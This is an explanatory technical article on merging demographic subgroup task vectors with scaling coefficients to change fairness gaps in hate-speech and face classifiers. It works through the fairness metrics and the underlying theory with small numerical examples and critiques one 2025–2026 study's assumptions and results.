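# Merging subgroup task vectors to adjust fairness between groups, and how far scaling coefficients control the result

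## What is a subgroup task vector, and how are gaps between groups measured?

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks into one network without further training. It is usually used to give one model the skills of several specialised ones. A smaller line of research applies it to demographic groups. Researchers train a separate copy of a model on each group's data (comments about women, comments about men, and so on), record how each copy's weights changed, multiply those changes by a number and add them all to the original model. If changing that number reliably changed how well the final model served each group, a developer could adjust fairness without retraining the model.

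In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first systematic study of the idea. They conclude that merging can narrow the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. The significance of that conclusion depends on which task vectors they added to which model, and on how they measured the gaps.

### From base model to subgroup vector

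A neural network turns an input into an output using numbers called weights, which training adjusts. LLaMA-2 7B, the largest model in the study, has about seven billion weights. The base model, written θ₀, is the network after its first, general round of training. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one purpose, such as comments that people have labelled hateful or not hateful. The usual way to build a hate-speech classifier is joint fine-tuning, which pools the data of all groups and updates every weight on the pool.

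Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while training fewer weights. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k). Their product BA replaces the change that full fine-tuning would have made to W. A small r keeps the number of trained weights low. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix holds 16 million weights, but with r = 8, the setting in the study, B and A together hold 64,000. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on text and image models and found no consistent pattern of LoRA treating groups less evenly. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues reused much of that experimental design, with both LoRA and joint fine-tuning as baselines.

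A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, taken one weight at a time:

Δθ = θ_task − θ₀

If a model had only two weights, 2.0 and 5.0, and fine-tuning moved them to 2.4 and 4.9, the task vector would be (0.4, −0.1). Adding it to the base model gives the fine-tuned model. Adding half of it gives a model halfway between the two, and subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way. The scaling coefficient, λ, is the number the task vector is multiplied by before it is added.

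The idea goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* by Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model's weights, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. They also added together the vectors for eight image-classification tasks. The merged model kept, on average, 91.2% of the accuracy of eight specialised models, while a single model trained jointly on all eight tasks kept 99.4%. Merging therefore reduced accuracy even in this early work, but it made it possible to add a ninth task without retraining on the first eight or keeping their data.

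In one experiment, they wanted to improve accuracy on a subpopulation with no training data, so they built a vector for it from the vectors of three others. In their simplified example, the vector for sketches of lions is the vector for sketches of dogs, plus the one for photographs of lions, minus the one for photographs of dogs. Accuracy on the subpopulation without training data rose by 3.4 percentage points on average. The subpopulations were kinds of pictures rather than groups of people, but the experiment suggested that weight changes learned on one slice of the data can help on another.

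In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) describe merging as a mainstream part of developing language models, with public toolkits such as MergeKit and merged models at the top of leaderboards. They stress above all that the merged models should share a base model. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting weights tend to stay in one region where the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is low, and points between them are then usually good models too. For two copies θ₁ and θ₂, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of their separate losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This limit is smaller when the copies are closer together. The bound applies to averaging the copies, and the difference between an average and a sum is important.

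A subgroup task vector is a task vector whose fine-tuning data came from one demographic group only. How data is assigned to a group depends on the dataset. In the Berkeley D-Lab hate-speech data, which both fairness studies use, a text belongs to the group it targets, regardless of who wrote it. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, a photo belongs to the group of the person pictured. The groups also differ widely in size. The gender portion of the D-Lab data in the study by Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues has 3,546 texts in seven groups, of which 2,057 target women, 817 target men and 59 target a residual group labelled "other". Each of the seven vectors mixes what is needed to recognise hate speech in general with what is specific to hate speech about that group, and the subtraction that produces the vector does not separate the two.

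### Adding the vectors

With one vector per group, the general formula for the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + Σ λ_g Δθ_g

where the sum runs over the groups g and each group has its own coefficient λ_g. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, write merging in this general form, with a separate coefficient for every vector. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) show it too, in their conference slides, next to a simpler version in which one λ multiplies everything. Their experiments use the simpler version.

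The main reason to prefer a common coefficient is that it requires far fewer evaluations. If a developer tries the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a common coefficient for seven groups requires evaluating eleven models. Separate coefficients for each group give 11⁷ combinations, about 19.5 million, although a cleverer search would not need to try them all. Ilharco and colleagues tried separate coefficients in the experiment with sketches and photographs, which had only three vectors. Accuracy was 0.7 points higher on average than with a single coefficient, but the search took roughly a hundred times as many evaluations.

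But a common coefficient scales all the groups' vectors together, so a developer who wants to improve fairness can't use it to do more for one group and leave the others as they are.

Two constructions appear in the experiments, and they answer different needs. Task addition starts from the base model and adds every group's vector with a common coefficient:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σ Δθ_g

Injection starts from a model that has already gone through joint fine-tuning on all groups, and adds the vector of a single group g:

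θ = θ_joint + λ Δθ_g

At λ = 0, the first formula (task addition) gives the base model, which has not been trained for the task, while the second (injection) gives a finished classifier. A low λ therefore produces an undertrained model in task addition, but only a small adjustment to a trained model in injection. In injection, Δθ_g is still the difference from the base model, even though the joint model has already trained on group g's data along with the other groups' data. Injecting the vector therefore amounts to applying what was learned from that group a second time, to a model that has already partly learned it.

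Now for sums and averages. If a developer adds G vectors with λ = 1/G, the base model cancels out and what remains is the plain average of the fine-tuned models:

θ₀ + (1/G) Σ (θ_g − θ₀) = (1/G) Σ θ_g

Ilharco and colleagues note that with two vectors, λ = 0.5 gives the average. With seven vectors, λ = 1/7, or about 0.14, gives the average. Setting λ to 1 adds the full sum, which moves the model in the same direction as the average but seven times as far. If λ is varied in steps of 0.1, only 0 and 0.1 keep a seven-group model within the region spanned by the base model and its fine-tuned copies. Higher values extrapolate beyond that region, and Song and Zheng's bound does not cover them. In Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues' main experiment, the coefficient with the best training accuracy was 0.8 for gender, with seven groups, and 0.5 for race, with eight. These are 5.6 and four times the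 values that give the average.

The length of the sum depends on the directions of the vectors. Seven vectors of equal length add up to a vector seven times as long as each one if they all point the same way, but only √7 (about 2.6) times as long if they are all at right angles to each other. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are usually close to right angles, with larger overlaps between similar tasks. Subgroup vectors all come from the same task, so they probably overlap more and have a longer sum than vectors from different tasks.

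Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues describe their "balanced" model both as the model with every coefficient at 1 and as the base model plus the average of the vectors. These are the same model only when there is a single group, but their theorem about the fairest coefficient relies on the two being equivalent.

### Measuring the gaps

The classifiers here either flag a comment as hateful or let it pass. Four rates describe how they treat a group.

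- Accuracy is the share of all the group's comments that it gets right.
- The flagging rate is the share that it flags, rightly or wrongly.
- The true-positive rate is the share of the truly hateful comments that it flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the harmless comments that it flags.

The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the difference in flagging rate between two groups. The equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of the differences in their true-positive and false-positive rates. Zero is the best score on both.

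Suppose two groups have 100 comments each. In group A, 40 comments are hateful. The classifier flags 32 of them and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 harmless ones. In group B, 20 are hateful. The classifier flags 12 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 harmless ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (32 + 54)/100 = 0.86 | (12 + 76)/100 = 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Flagging rate | 38/100 = 0.38 | 16/100 = 0.16 | 0.22 |
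| True-positive rate | 32/40 = 0.80 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | 6/60 = 0.10 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The DPD is 0.22 and the EOD is 0.20. The classifier misses 40% of the hateful comments aimed at group B and only 20% of those aimed at group A, even though its accuracy is slightly higher for B. Accuracy is higher for B because most comments about B are harmless, and harmless comments are easier to classify. Near-equal accuracy across groups, which Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues report for their models, is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment.

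When there are more than two groups, the gaps between them can be reported in several ways. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn software toolkit, subtracts the lowest rate from the highest. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues report a DPD and an EOD for each group, their averages, and the worst-case gap, which is the largest among the groups. The worst case matters most, since an average over seven groups can look fine while one group fares badly. It is also the noisiest of these measures. Ding and colleagues held out a fifth of their data for testing, so a group with 59 texts would have about twelve test texts. If five of those were hateful, changing the prediction for one of the five would shift the group's true-positive rate by 20 percentage points. When several gaps are this noisy, the largest tends to reflect noise. The Fairlearn documentation warns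 about both small groups and many comparisons.

### Unequal base rates, and a classifier that flags nobody

In the worked example, a perfect classifier would flag exactly the 40 hateful comments about group A and the 20 about group B. Its accuracy would be 1 for both groups and its EOD would be 0, but its DPD would be 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20, because the groups' base rates (their shares of truly positive cases) differ by that amount. Eliminating every mistake would therefore reduce the DPD only from 0.22 to 0.20.

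Reducing the DPD to zero would introduce errors. Even the most accurate classifier that flags 30 comments in each group would miss 10 hateful comments about A and flag 10 harmless ones about B. The true-positive rates would then be 0.75 for A and 1 for B, and the EOD would rise from 0 to 0.25.

| Classifier | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | DPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
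| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 30 flags per group, best choices | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Flags nobody | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

There is a small formula behind the table. A group's flagging rate equals its true-positive rate times its base rate, plus its false-positive rate times the rest. If two groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and the same false-positive rate (FPR), so that the EOD is zero, the difference in flagging rates comes to

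DPD = |TPR − FPR| × (difference in base rates)

When base rates differ, both gaps can be zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier flags harmless comments at the same rate as hateful ones and is useless for telling them apart.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related, better-known conflict for risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions: a score of, say, 0.7 means a 70% chance in every group (calibration), the average score of truly positive people is the same in every group, and so is the average score of truly negative people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The last two conditions are closely related to a zero EOD. Equal flagging rates are a separate condition, which Kleinberg et al. note is neither feasible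 nor desirable in many settings.

Which gap matters for hate speech is disputed. Ding and colleagues hold that a moderation system should flag comments equally often across groups, which makes DPD a relevant measure. According to Fairlearn, that kind of demand makes sense if the data misrepresent the world, or if they represent it correctly but the state of affairs is itself unjust. The second case doesn't seem to justify equal flagging here. If people really do write more hateful comments about one group, that is unjust, but flagging fewer of those comments would not help the group. EOD seems the better guide for this task if the labels are sound. That is uncertain, because Ding and colleagues kept only one person's annotation for texts that had several, and turned a continuous hatefulness score into a yes or no by cutting it at 0.5.

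The bottom row of the second table is relevant to any claim about narrower gaps. A classifier that flags nothing has true-positive and false-positive rates of zero in every group, so its DPD and EOD are both zero. Both are also zero for a classifier that flags everything. When a model moves part of the way towards either extreme, both gaps will often shrink. Accuracy does not always reveal this shift. In the example, flagging nothing would reduce overall accuracy to 0.70, a noticeable drop, but on a data set where one comment in twenty is toxic, a classifier that flags nothing is right 95% of the time.

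## Why would adding one group's weight update change outcomes for several groups?

The model uses the same weights to score every comment, whichever group it is about. Fine-tuning on comments about women changes those weights, so adding the resulting vector also changes the scores of comments about men. Whether men gain or lose depends mainly on whether the two groups' data push the weights in similar directions.

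### One group's update and another group's loss

Write L_g(θ) for group g's loss, the average error that weights θ make on that group's training data. The gradient ∇L_g(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic method of training, takes repeated steps the opposite way, and the learning rate, η, sets their size. After one step from the base model, the task vector is

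Δθ_g = −η ∇L_g(θ₀)

Adding λ times this vector changes the loss of another group, h, by approximately

λ ∇L_h(θ₀) · Δθ_g = −λη ∇L_h(θ₀) · ∇L_g(θ₀)

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the two groups' updates are aligned, and the step that lowers g's loss also lowers h's, whereas a negative value means the step raises h's loss. This effect of one group's update on another is called interference, even when it is beneficial.

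Fine-tuning takes many steps, and *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this affects the result of adding task vectors. It studies full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all of a task's data, so one epoch (one pass through the data) is one step. After one epoch with learning rate η, adding the task vectors with a common coefficient λ gives exactly the same weights as one step of joint training on the sum of the tasks' losses with learning rate λη. From the second epoch on, the two results differ by a term of order η², because the fine-tuned copies now have different weights and each computes its gradients at its own. The bound on this term grows with the number of tasks and roughly with the square of the number of epochs. *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) also traces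 the errors of weighted averaging to mismatched gradients.

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned models on seven image benchmarks. The first epoch contributed the largest share of the total gradient length, and the gradients of the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Merging models trained for one epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

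The exact result does not cover training on small random batches or with optimisers such as Adam, and the bound does not cover transformers such as LLaMA-2. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 for four epochs in batches of 16. For their models, the gradient account is a guide to which groups a vector is likely to help, but not to how much it will help them.

### Two groups and two weights

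Suppose a model has two weights and starts at (0, 0). Group A's loss is half the squared distance from the weights to the point a = (1, 0), and group B's is half the squared distance to b = (0.6, 0.8). Both points are at distance 1 from the start, so both losses begin at 0.5. Fine-tuning on A alone moves the weights to a, and fine-tuning on B alone moves them to b, so the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.6, so they are partly aligned.

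| Coefficients for A and B | Merged weights | Loss, A | Loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | (1, 0) | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.92, 0.16) | 0.016 | 0.256 |

Adding only A's vector lowers B's loss from 0.5 to 0.4, although no data about B went into it. If A's vector is scaled by λ, B's loss is 0.5 − 0.6λ + 0.5λ², which falls to 0.32 at λ = 0.6 and then rises, passing its starting value at λ = 1.2. The first-order account includes only the −0.6λ term. The λ² term comes from the curvature of the loss. If b were at (−0.6, 0.8), the vectors would be opposed, and adding A's vector in full would raise B's loss from 0.5 to 1.6.

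Using a coefficient of 0.5 for both updates averages the two fine-tuned models and gives each group a loss of 0.10. With a coefficient of 1 for both, the merged weights overshoot and end up as far from each group's best point as the base weights were, so both losses return to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also note that merging in a single jump from the base model can overshoot the joint optimum.

Coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 favour A. No common coefficient could do so here, because the example is symmetrical and the two losses are equal at every λ. Real groups are less symmetrical. Suppose B has so little data that its fine-tuning stops a quarter of the way to b, at (0.15, 0.2). A common λ of 0.5 then gives losses of 0.095 for A and 0.245 for B, and a λ of 1 gives 0.031 and 0.331. The gap grows from 0 at λ = 0 to 0.15 at λ = 0.5 and 0.30 at λ = 1. A common coefficient can therefore change the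 gap between groups, but the vectors determine whether it widens or narrows, and the developer can influence that only by choosing λ.

### Coefficients as weights on the groups' losses

In the example, 0.8 and 0.2 can also be read as weights on the two losses. The weighted loss 0.8L_A + 0.2L_B is lowest at 0.8a + 0.2b = (0.92, 0.16), which is the merged model. The gradient account gives a similar reading for any loss. If every task vector is one gradient step, then

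θ₀ + Σ λ_g Δθ_g = θ₀ − η Σ λ_g ∇L_g(θ₀)

and the merged model is one step of training on a loss in which group g counts λ_g times. The coefficients also do a second job, because their total sets the length of the step. Coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 weight the groups in the same way as 1 and 1, yet in the table they give losses of 0.10 and 0.50.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues state the weighted-loss reading as Lemma 1 of their theory. According to the lemma, the merged model approximately minimises

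Σ λ_g [L_g(θ₀) + ∇L_g(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)]

This expression replaces each group's loss with its linear approximation at the base model, so it has no minimum unless its slope is zero. In the two-group example with both coefficients at 1, the expression is 1 − 1.6θ₁ − 0.8θ₂, which keeps falling as the weights increase. The proof describes minimising a "quadratic form", but the expression has no quadratic term.

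A penalty on distance from the base model repairs the lemma:

Σ λ_g ∇L_g(θ₀) · (θ − θ₀) + (1/2η) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The derivative is zero at θ = θ₀ − η Σ λ_g ∇L_g(θ₀), which is the merged model if each task vector is a single gradient step with learning rate η.

Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning*, derive a version that does without the single step. In their account, task arithmetic minimises

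Σ λ_g ½‖θ − θ_g‖² + (1 − Σ λ_g) ½‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ_g is the model fine-tuned on group g. Here the approximation is that each group's loss rises equally fast in every direction around its own fine-tuned model. It is exact at that model and gets worse with distance. The second term penalises distance from the base model as long as the coefficients sum to less than 1. Above 1 its sign flips, and the formula rewards moving away from the base model. With seven groups and λ = 0.8 the coefficients sum to 5.6, so the factor on that term is −4.6. It is hard to see such a model as a compromise between the groups' losses.

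Changing the group weights does not by itself imply a higher DPD. In the version of the example where B's fine-tuning stops early, coefficients of 1 and 1 leave a gap in loss of 0.30, while 0.5 and 2 bring both losses to 0.10. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues infer from their lemma that moving any λ_g away from 1 changes the group weights and so increases DPD. This inference also requires assuming that the groups' data are alike apart from the group label, and their bounds on DPD and EOD depend on the same assumption.

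### Equal coefficients can hide unequal weights

*Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning* (Tao, Mason and colleagues, 2024) compares merging with federated averaging, a method for training on data that must stay where they are stored. Each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own data, then a server averages the changes and adds the average to the shared model, usually over many rounds. Task arithmetic is the same calculation with one round. With T tasks, a coefficient of λ corresponds to a server that multiplies the average change by λT. This equivalence follows from algebra and holds for any number of training steps.

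The theory of federated averaging requires stricter conditions. For convex, smooth losses, with equal training on every task and plain averaging, Tao and colleagues identify two sources of error that longer fine-tuning cannot remove. One comes from averaging in only a single round. The other grows as the tasks' gradients at the joint optimum disagree more. Both are smaller when the base model starts closer to that optimum.

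The analysis of unequal training matters more for demographic groups. If tasks differ in learning rate or number of steps, a common λ does not weight them equally. Each task's weight is the sum of its learning rates over its training steps, divided by the total of these sums for all tasks. The weights are equal if every task uses the same learning-rate schedule and number of steps.

In the D-Lab gender data, 2,057 texts target women and 59 target the group "other". If a fifth of each is held out for testing, four epochs in batches of 16 take about 410 steps for women and 12 for "other". At a common λ, the loss for women therefore gets about 34 times the weight of the loss for "other". Joint fine-tuning weights the groups in nearly the same way, since every text counts once. To first order, task addition at λ = 1 therefore makes about the same total update as joint fine-tuning and does nothing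 extra for small groups. Any difference in fairness between the two methods would have to come from a different λ or from effects beyond first order, such as those of curvature and the optimiser.

In *Improving General Text Embedding Model*, a 2024 paper on merging text-embedding models, the length of a task vector grew in proportion to the amount of training data. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues cite this result as a sign that overrepresented tasks can dominate a merged model.

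Tao and colleagues merged eight image-classification vectors to measure the effect of unequal training. When the vectors had been trained with different learning rates and numbers of steps, the merged model kept 67.3% of the specialised models' accuracy, compared with 77.3% when training was matched. Correcting for the summed learning rates raised this only to 69.6%. Shrinking any vector longer than a set limit raised it to 74.8%, so much of the damage seems to come from a few very long vectors. Applied to subgroups, this limit would mostly shrink the vectors of the largest groups.

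### From scores to flags

The model's weights determine each comment's score, and the classifier flags the comment if that score reaches a threshold t, which is the same for all groups. DPD and EOD depend on these yes-or-no decisions. A small change in the weights shifts every score a little, but a decision changes only when a score crosses t. The effect on a group's flagging rate therefore depends on how many of its comments score close to t.

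In the earlier worked example, the classifier flags 38 of group A's 100 comments and 16 of group B's. Suppose merging lowers every score by 0.05, and that 10 of A's comments and 2 of B's had scored less than 0.05 above the threshold. The flags fall to 28 and 14, and the DPD falls from 0.22 to 0.14. If 8 of A's 10 lost flags and 1 of B's 2 were on hateful comments, the true-positive rates become 24/40 = 0.60 and 11/20 = 0.55, and the EOD falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Accuracy for A drops from 0.86 to 0.80, while B's stays at 0.88. Both fairness measures improve through levelling down, in which the gap narrows because the better-served group becomes worse off. Here, the classifier misses more hate speech about A, and B gains nothing.

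Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues need two assumptions to get from scores to flags. The first is that few scores lie near the threshold t, so a small change in the weights, which cannot move any score far, changes few flags. The second is that a group's average score equals the share of its comments that the classifier flags. This second assumption is strong, because even well-calibrated scores can violate it. If 100 comments all score 0.4 and 40 of them are hateful, the scores are well calibrated, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. In the earlier example with two groups, both average scores fall by 0.05, so the difference between them does not change, yet the DPD falls by 0.08.

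### Groups that the base model hardly separates

The direction of a group's vector depends on how the base model represents that group's data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested an intervention closely related to merging, rather than merging itself. They kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. This changes the group's weight in the loss, as a group-specific coefficient does.

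The effect of a group's share of the data on its accuracy varied widely across chest X-rays, skin images and the Civil Comments toxicity data, with slopes from 0 to 0.14. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. Three common explanations failed to predict these differences: how rare the group was in the earlier training data, how poorly the model initially performed on it, and how unbalanced its labels were.

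Separation between groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from an input just before its final decision, did predict how much their accuracy changed with their shares of the training data. Alloula and colleagues measure this separation as the total variation distance between the representations of two groups' cases that have the same true label. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. They prove that if the distance is at most ε and only the last layer is fine-tuned, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy. The correlation between separation and sensitivity also appeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, where the slopes were up to ten times steeper. In one experiment, they trained a model to separate the groups less,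 and the distance fell by about 13% while the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to zero.

Demographic groups were generally less separated than groups defined by how an image was made. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging procedure or view raised average group accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

If the groups in hate-speech data are similarly close together, their gradients will mostly agree, and their vectors will mostly encode the same general information about hate speech. Group-specific coefficients would then act much like a common one and do little to raise one group's accuracy relative to another's. They could still change the DPD, however. Two groups with identical representations for each label have the same true-positive and false-positive rates, so any DPD between them comes from their different base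 rates. That DPD shrinks if the merged model gets worse at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

### Limiting interference

Many researchers who study merging prefer task vectors that overlap little. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats near-zero cosine similarity as benign, partly because earlier work found that raising the similarity while holding each model's own performance fixed made the merged model collapse. This seems to contradict the claim that aligned updates help.

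Alignment between the groups' task vectors helps when the scaling coefficient is small and harms when it is large, which resolves most of the conflict over its effect. Suppose each of seven groups has a loss equal to half the squared distance to its own target point, and its task vector runs from the starting weights to that point, a distance of 1. If all seven points coincide, averaging the vectors (a coefficient of 1/7) reduces every loss from 0.5 to 0, but adding them in full (a coefficient of 1) raises every loss to 18. If the vectors are at right angles to each other, averaging reduces each loss only to 0.43, and adding them in full raises it only to 3.

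Some measures of interference miss this kind of overshooting. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) defines interference using the variance between the scaled task vectors, which is zero when the vectors are identical, however large they are. It can be positive when two vectors point the same way but differ in length, as the vectors for a large group and a small group probably would.

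Many of these researchers aim for weight disentanglement, which means that on data from one task, the merged model behaves as if only that task's vector had been added. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) show in *Mastering Task Arithmetic* that, to first order, this requires each vector to be at right angles to the gradient of the model's output on the other tasks' data. They measured departures from this condition for all 28 pairs of eight image tasks. Pairs with smaller departures kept more of their accuracy after merging, with correlations between departure and retained accuracy of −0.61 to −0.84 in three models.

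They then penalised the departures during fine-tuning and added all eight vectors with a coefficient of 1. One of the models kept 97.2% of the specialised models' accuracy. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same sum kept only 20.5%. It overshot so far that it classified 19.9% of images correctly, compared with 47.3% for the base model. Searching for a better coefficient raised the 20.5% to 78.0%. Without interference, the best coefficient for adding tasks is 1, because each vector has its full effect on its own data and no effect on other data.

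According to *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), disentanglement is guaranteed, to first order, if different tasks rely on separate features of the network, as classifying cars and reading handwritten digits might. The guarantee doesn't hold if tasks share features. Subgroups are close to the worst case, since detecting hate speech about women and about men is nearly the same task. The paper proposes a training penalty that makes the columns of each weight update orthogonal, which reduces interference even when features overlap.

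If such a penalty disentangled the subgroup vectors, λ_g would affect only group g, which is the control a developer wants. But the penalty would also remove helpful interference, such as the fall in B's loss from 0.5 to 0.4 in the two-group example. For the group "other", the model would have to learn to recognise hate speech from fewer than fifty of that group's own training texts. The fairness study shares five authors with *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, but it used ordinary fine-tuning without the penalty. Using the penalty would have required texts about the other groups, though not their labels, while training each group's model. It would also have required a linearised form of the network, which takes two to three times as long to compute an output.

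## Does merging all the subgroup vectors with one coefficient narrow the gaps?

Merging all the subgroup vectors with one coefficient sometimes narrows the gaps. Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues tried task addition with four models on three datasets, and in most comparisons the merged model had smaller worst-case gaps than joint fine-tuning. But the results for LLaMA2-7B, their largest model, are too uncertain to show a difference between the methods. The largest reductions came from DistilBERT, a small language model, and those figures have no margins of error. On face photographs the gaps narrowed, but the share of wrong answers rose from about 15% to 27%.

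### A design borrowed from research on LoRA

Most of the experimental design comes from Ding and colleagues, who designed it to test whether LoRA treats groups less evenly than full fine-tuning. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) and held out a different fifth of the data for testing each time. They also ran each classification task on two base models, and the choice of model affected the comparison. On the UTKFace photographs, LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning with ViT-Base, a vision model with 86 million weights, but equally fair with the stronger Swin-v2-Large. On hate speech about religious groups, which method was fairer could change between LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B.

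Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues kept two of the four models, LLaMA-2 and ViT-Base, and added task addition as a third method. They also ran two smaller language models on a second collection of comments.

| Data | Question for the classifier | Groups | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley D-Lab, 6,898 texts | Is the text hateful? | 7 gender, 8 race | LLaMA2-7B |
| Civil Comments | Is the comment toxic? | gender and race | DistilBERT (67 million weights) |
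| Civil Comments, a quarter of the data | Is the comment toxic? | gender only | Qwen2.5-0.5B (about 500 million weights) |
| UTKFace | Is the person over 30? | 2 gender, 5 race | ViT-Base |

The D-Lab data has 3,546 texts in the gender set and 3,352 in the race set. Ding and colleagues had 13,976 and 11,670, so the newer study uses roughly a quarter as much data. Its race groups range from 138 texts about Pacific Islanders to 1,007 about Black people.

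The UTKFace task also changed. Ding and colleagues sorted ages into nine bins and reported only each group's accuracy, because neither DPD nor EOD applies directly to nine possible answers. Splitting the ages at 30 makes the task binary, with "older" as the positive answer. EOD is the better measure here, since a low DPD is a doubtful goal if average age differs between the groups pictured.

For task addition on the D-Lab data, the researchers tried shared coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The joint fine-tuning and LoRA baselines used the pooled texts. The researchers trained all the D-Lab models at a learning rate of 0.00001, with three seeds.

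Training seven copies, one per gender group, takes about as many steps as training one copy on all the texts, so merging saves computation only when a developer later wants to change λ.

### Accuracy peaks early and the gaps shrink later

Accuracy climbs steeply from the untrained base model at λ = 0 and peaks at about λ = 0.2 on both the gender and the race data. The gaps are also larger there. Beyond 0.3, the gaps shrink while accuracy stays fairly level. In their conference slides, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues identify 0.5 to 0.8 as the range where accuracy stabilises and fairness improves.

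The best test accuracy therefore comes from a model only slightly beyond the plain average of the fine-tuned copies. Accuracy also holds up at λ = 0.8, much further from the average, because the individual vectors are short. Each copy trained briefly, on a fraction of the data and at a low learning rate, so even the full sum of the vectors moves the model only about as far as joint fine-tuning does.

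In the slides, the DPD averaged over the seven gender groups ranges from roughly 0.04 to 0.07, and the average EOD from roughly 0.06 to 0.12. Changing λ over its whole range therefore moves the average DPD by about three percentage points. If the test set is a fifth of the data, as in the original protocol, the five smallest gender groups have between 12 and 36 test texts each. Changing one prediction in each of those five groups, in every run, could move the average DPD by the same amount.

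The shape of the curves also doesn't show why the gaps shrink. A merged model might treat the groups more alike, or it might move towards flagging almost everything or almost nothing, which would also narrow both gaps. Flagging rates at each λ would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results include only accuracy, DPD and EOD.

The study compares joint fine-tuning, LoRA, task addition and injection, but it doesn't test a scaled version of the jointly fine-tuned model, which would have been easy to add. Joint fine-tuning also yields a task vector that a developer can scale by any λ, so it too offers the "control knob" described in the slides as missing from standard fine-tuning. If scaling this single vector produced the same curves, splitting the data by group would have contributed nothing.

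### Hate speech: about half the groups gain

The slides give results for the jointly fine-tuned model by gender group, which is the standard that merging has to beat.

| Group | Texts | Accuracy | DPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,057 | 0.757 | 0.088 | 0.129 |
| Men | 817 | 0.811 | 0.084 | 0.130 |
| Trans men | 178 | 0.826 | 0.060 | 0.103 |
| Trans, unspecified | 173 | 0.837 | 0.053 | 0.077 |
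| Trans women | 148 | 0.820 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Non-binary | 114 | 0.835 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| Other | 59 | 0.855 | 0.126 | 0.219 |

DPD compares two groups, so the figure for each of the seven groups presumably compares that group with everyone else. Women have by far the most training texts but the lowest accuracy, nearly ten points below "other". This agrees with Ding and colleagues, who found no strong link between a group's size and how well a model performed for it. A gap this large seems hard to reconcile with the statement by Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues that accuracy differences between groups are negligible.

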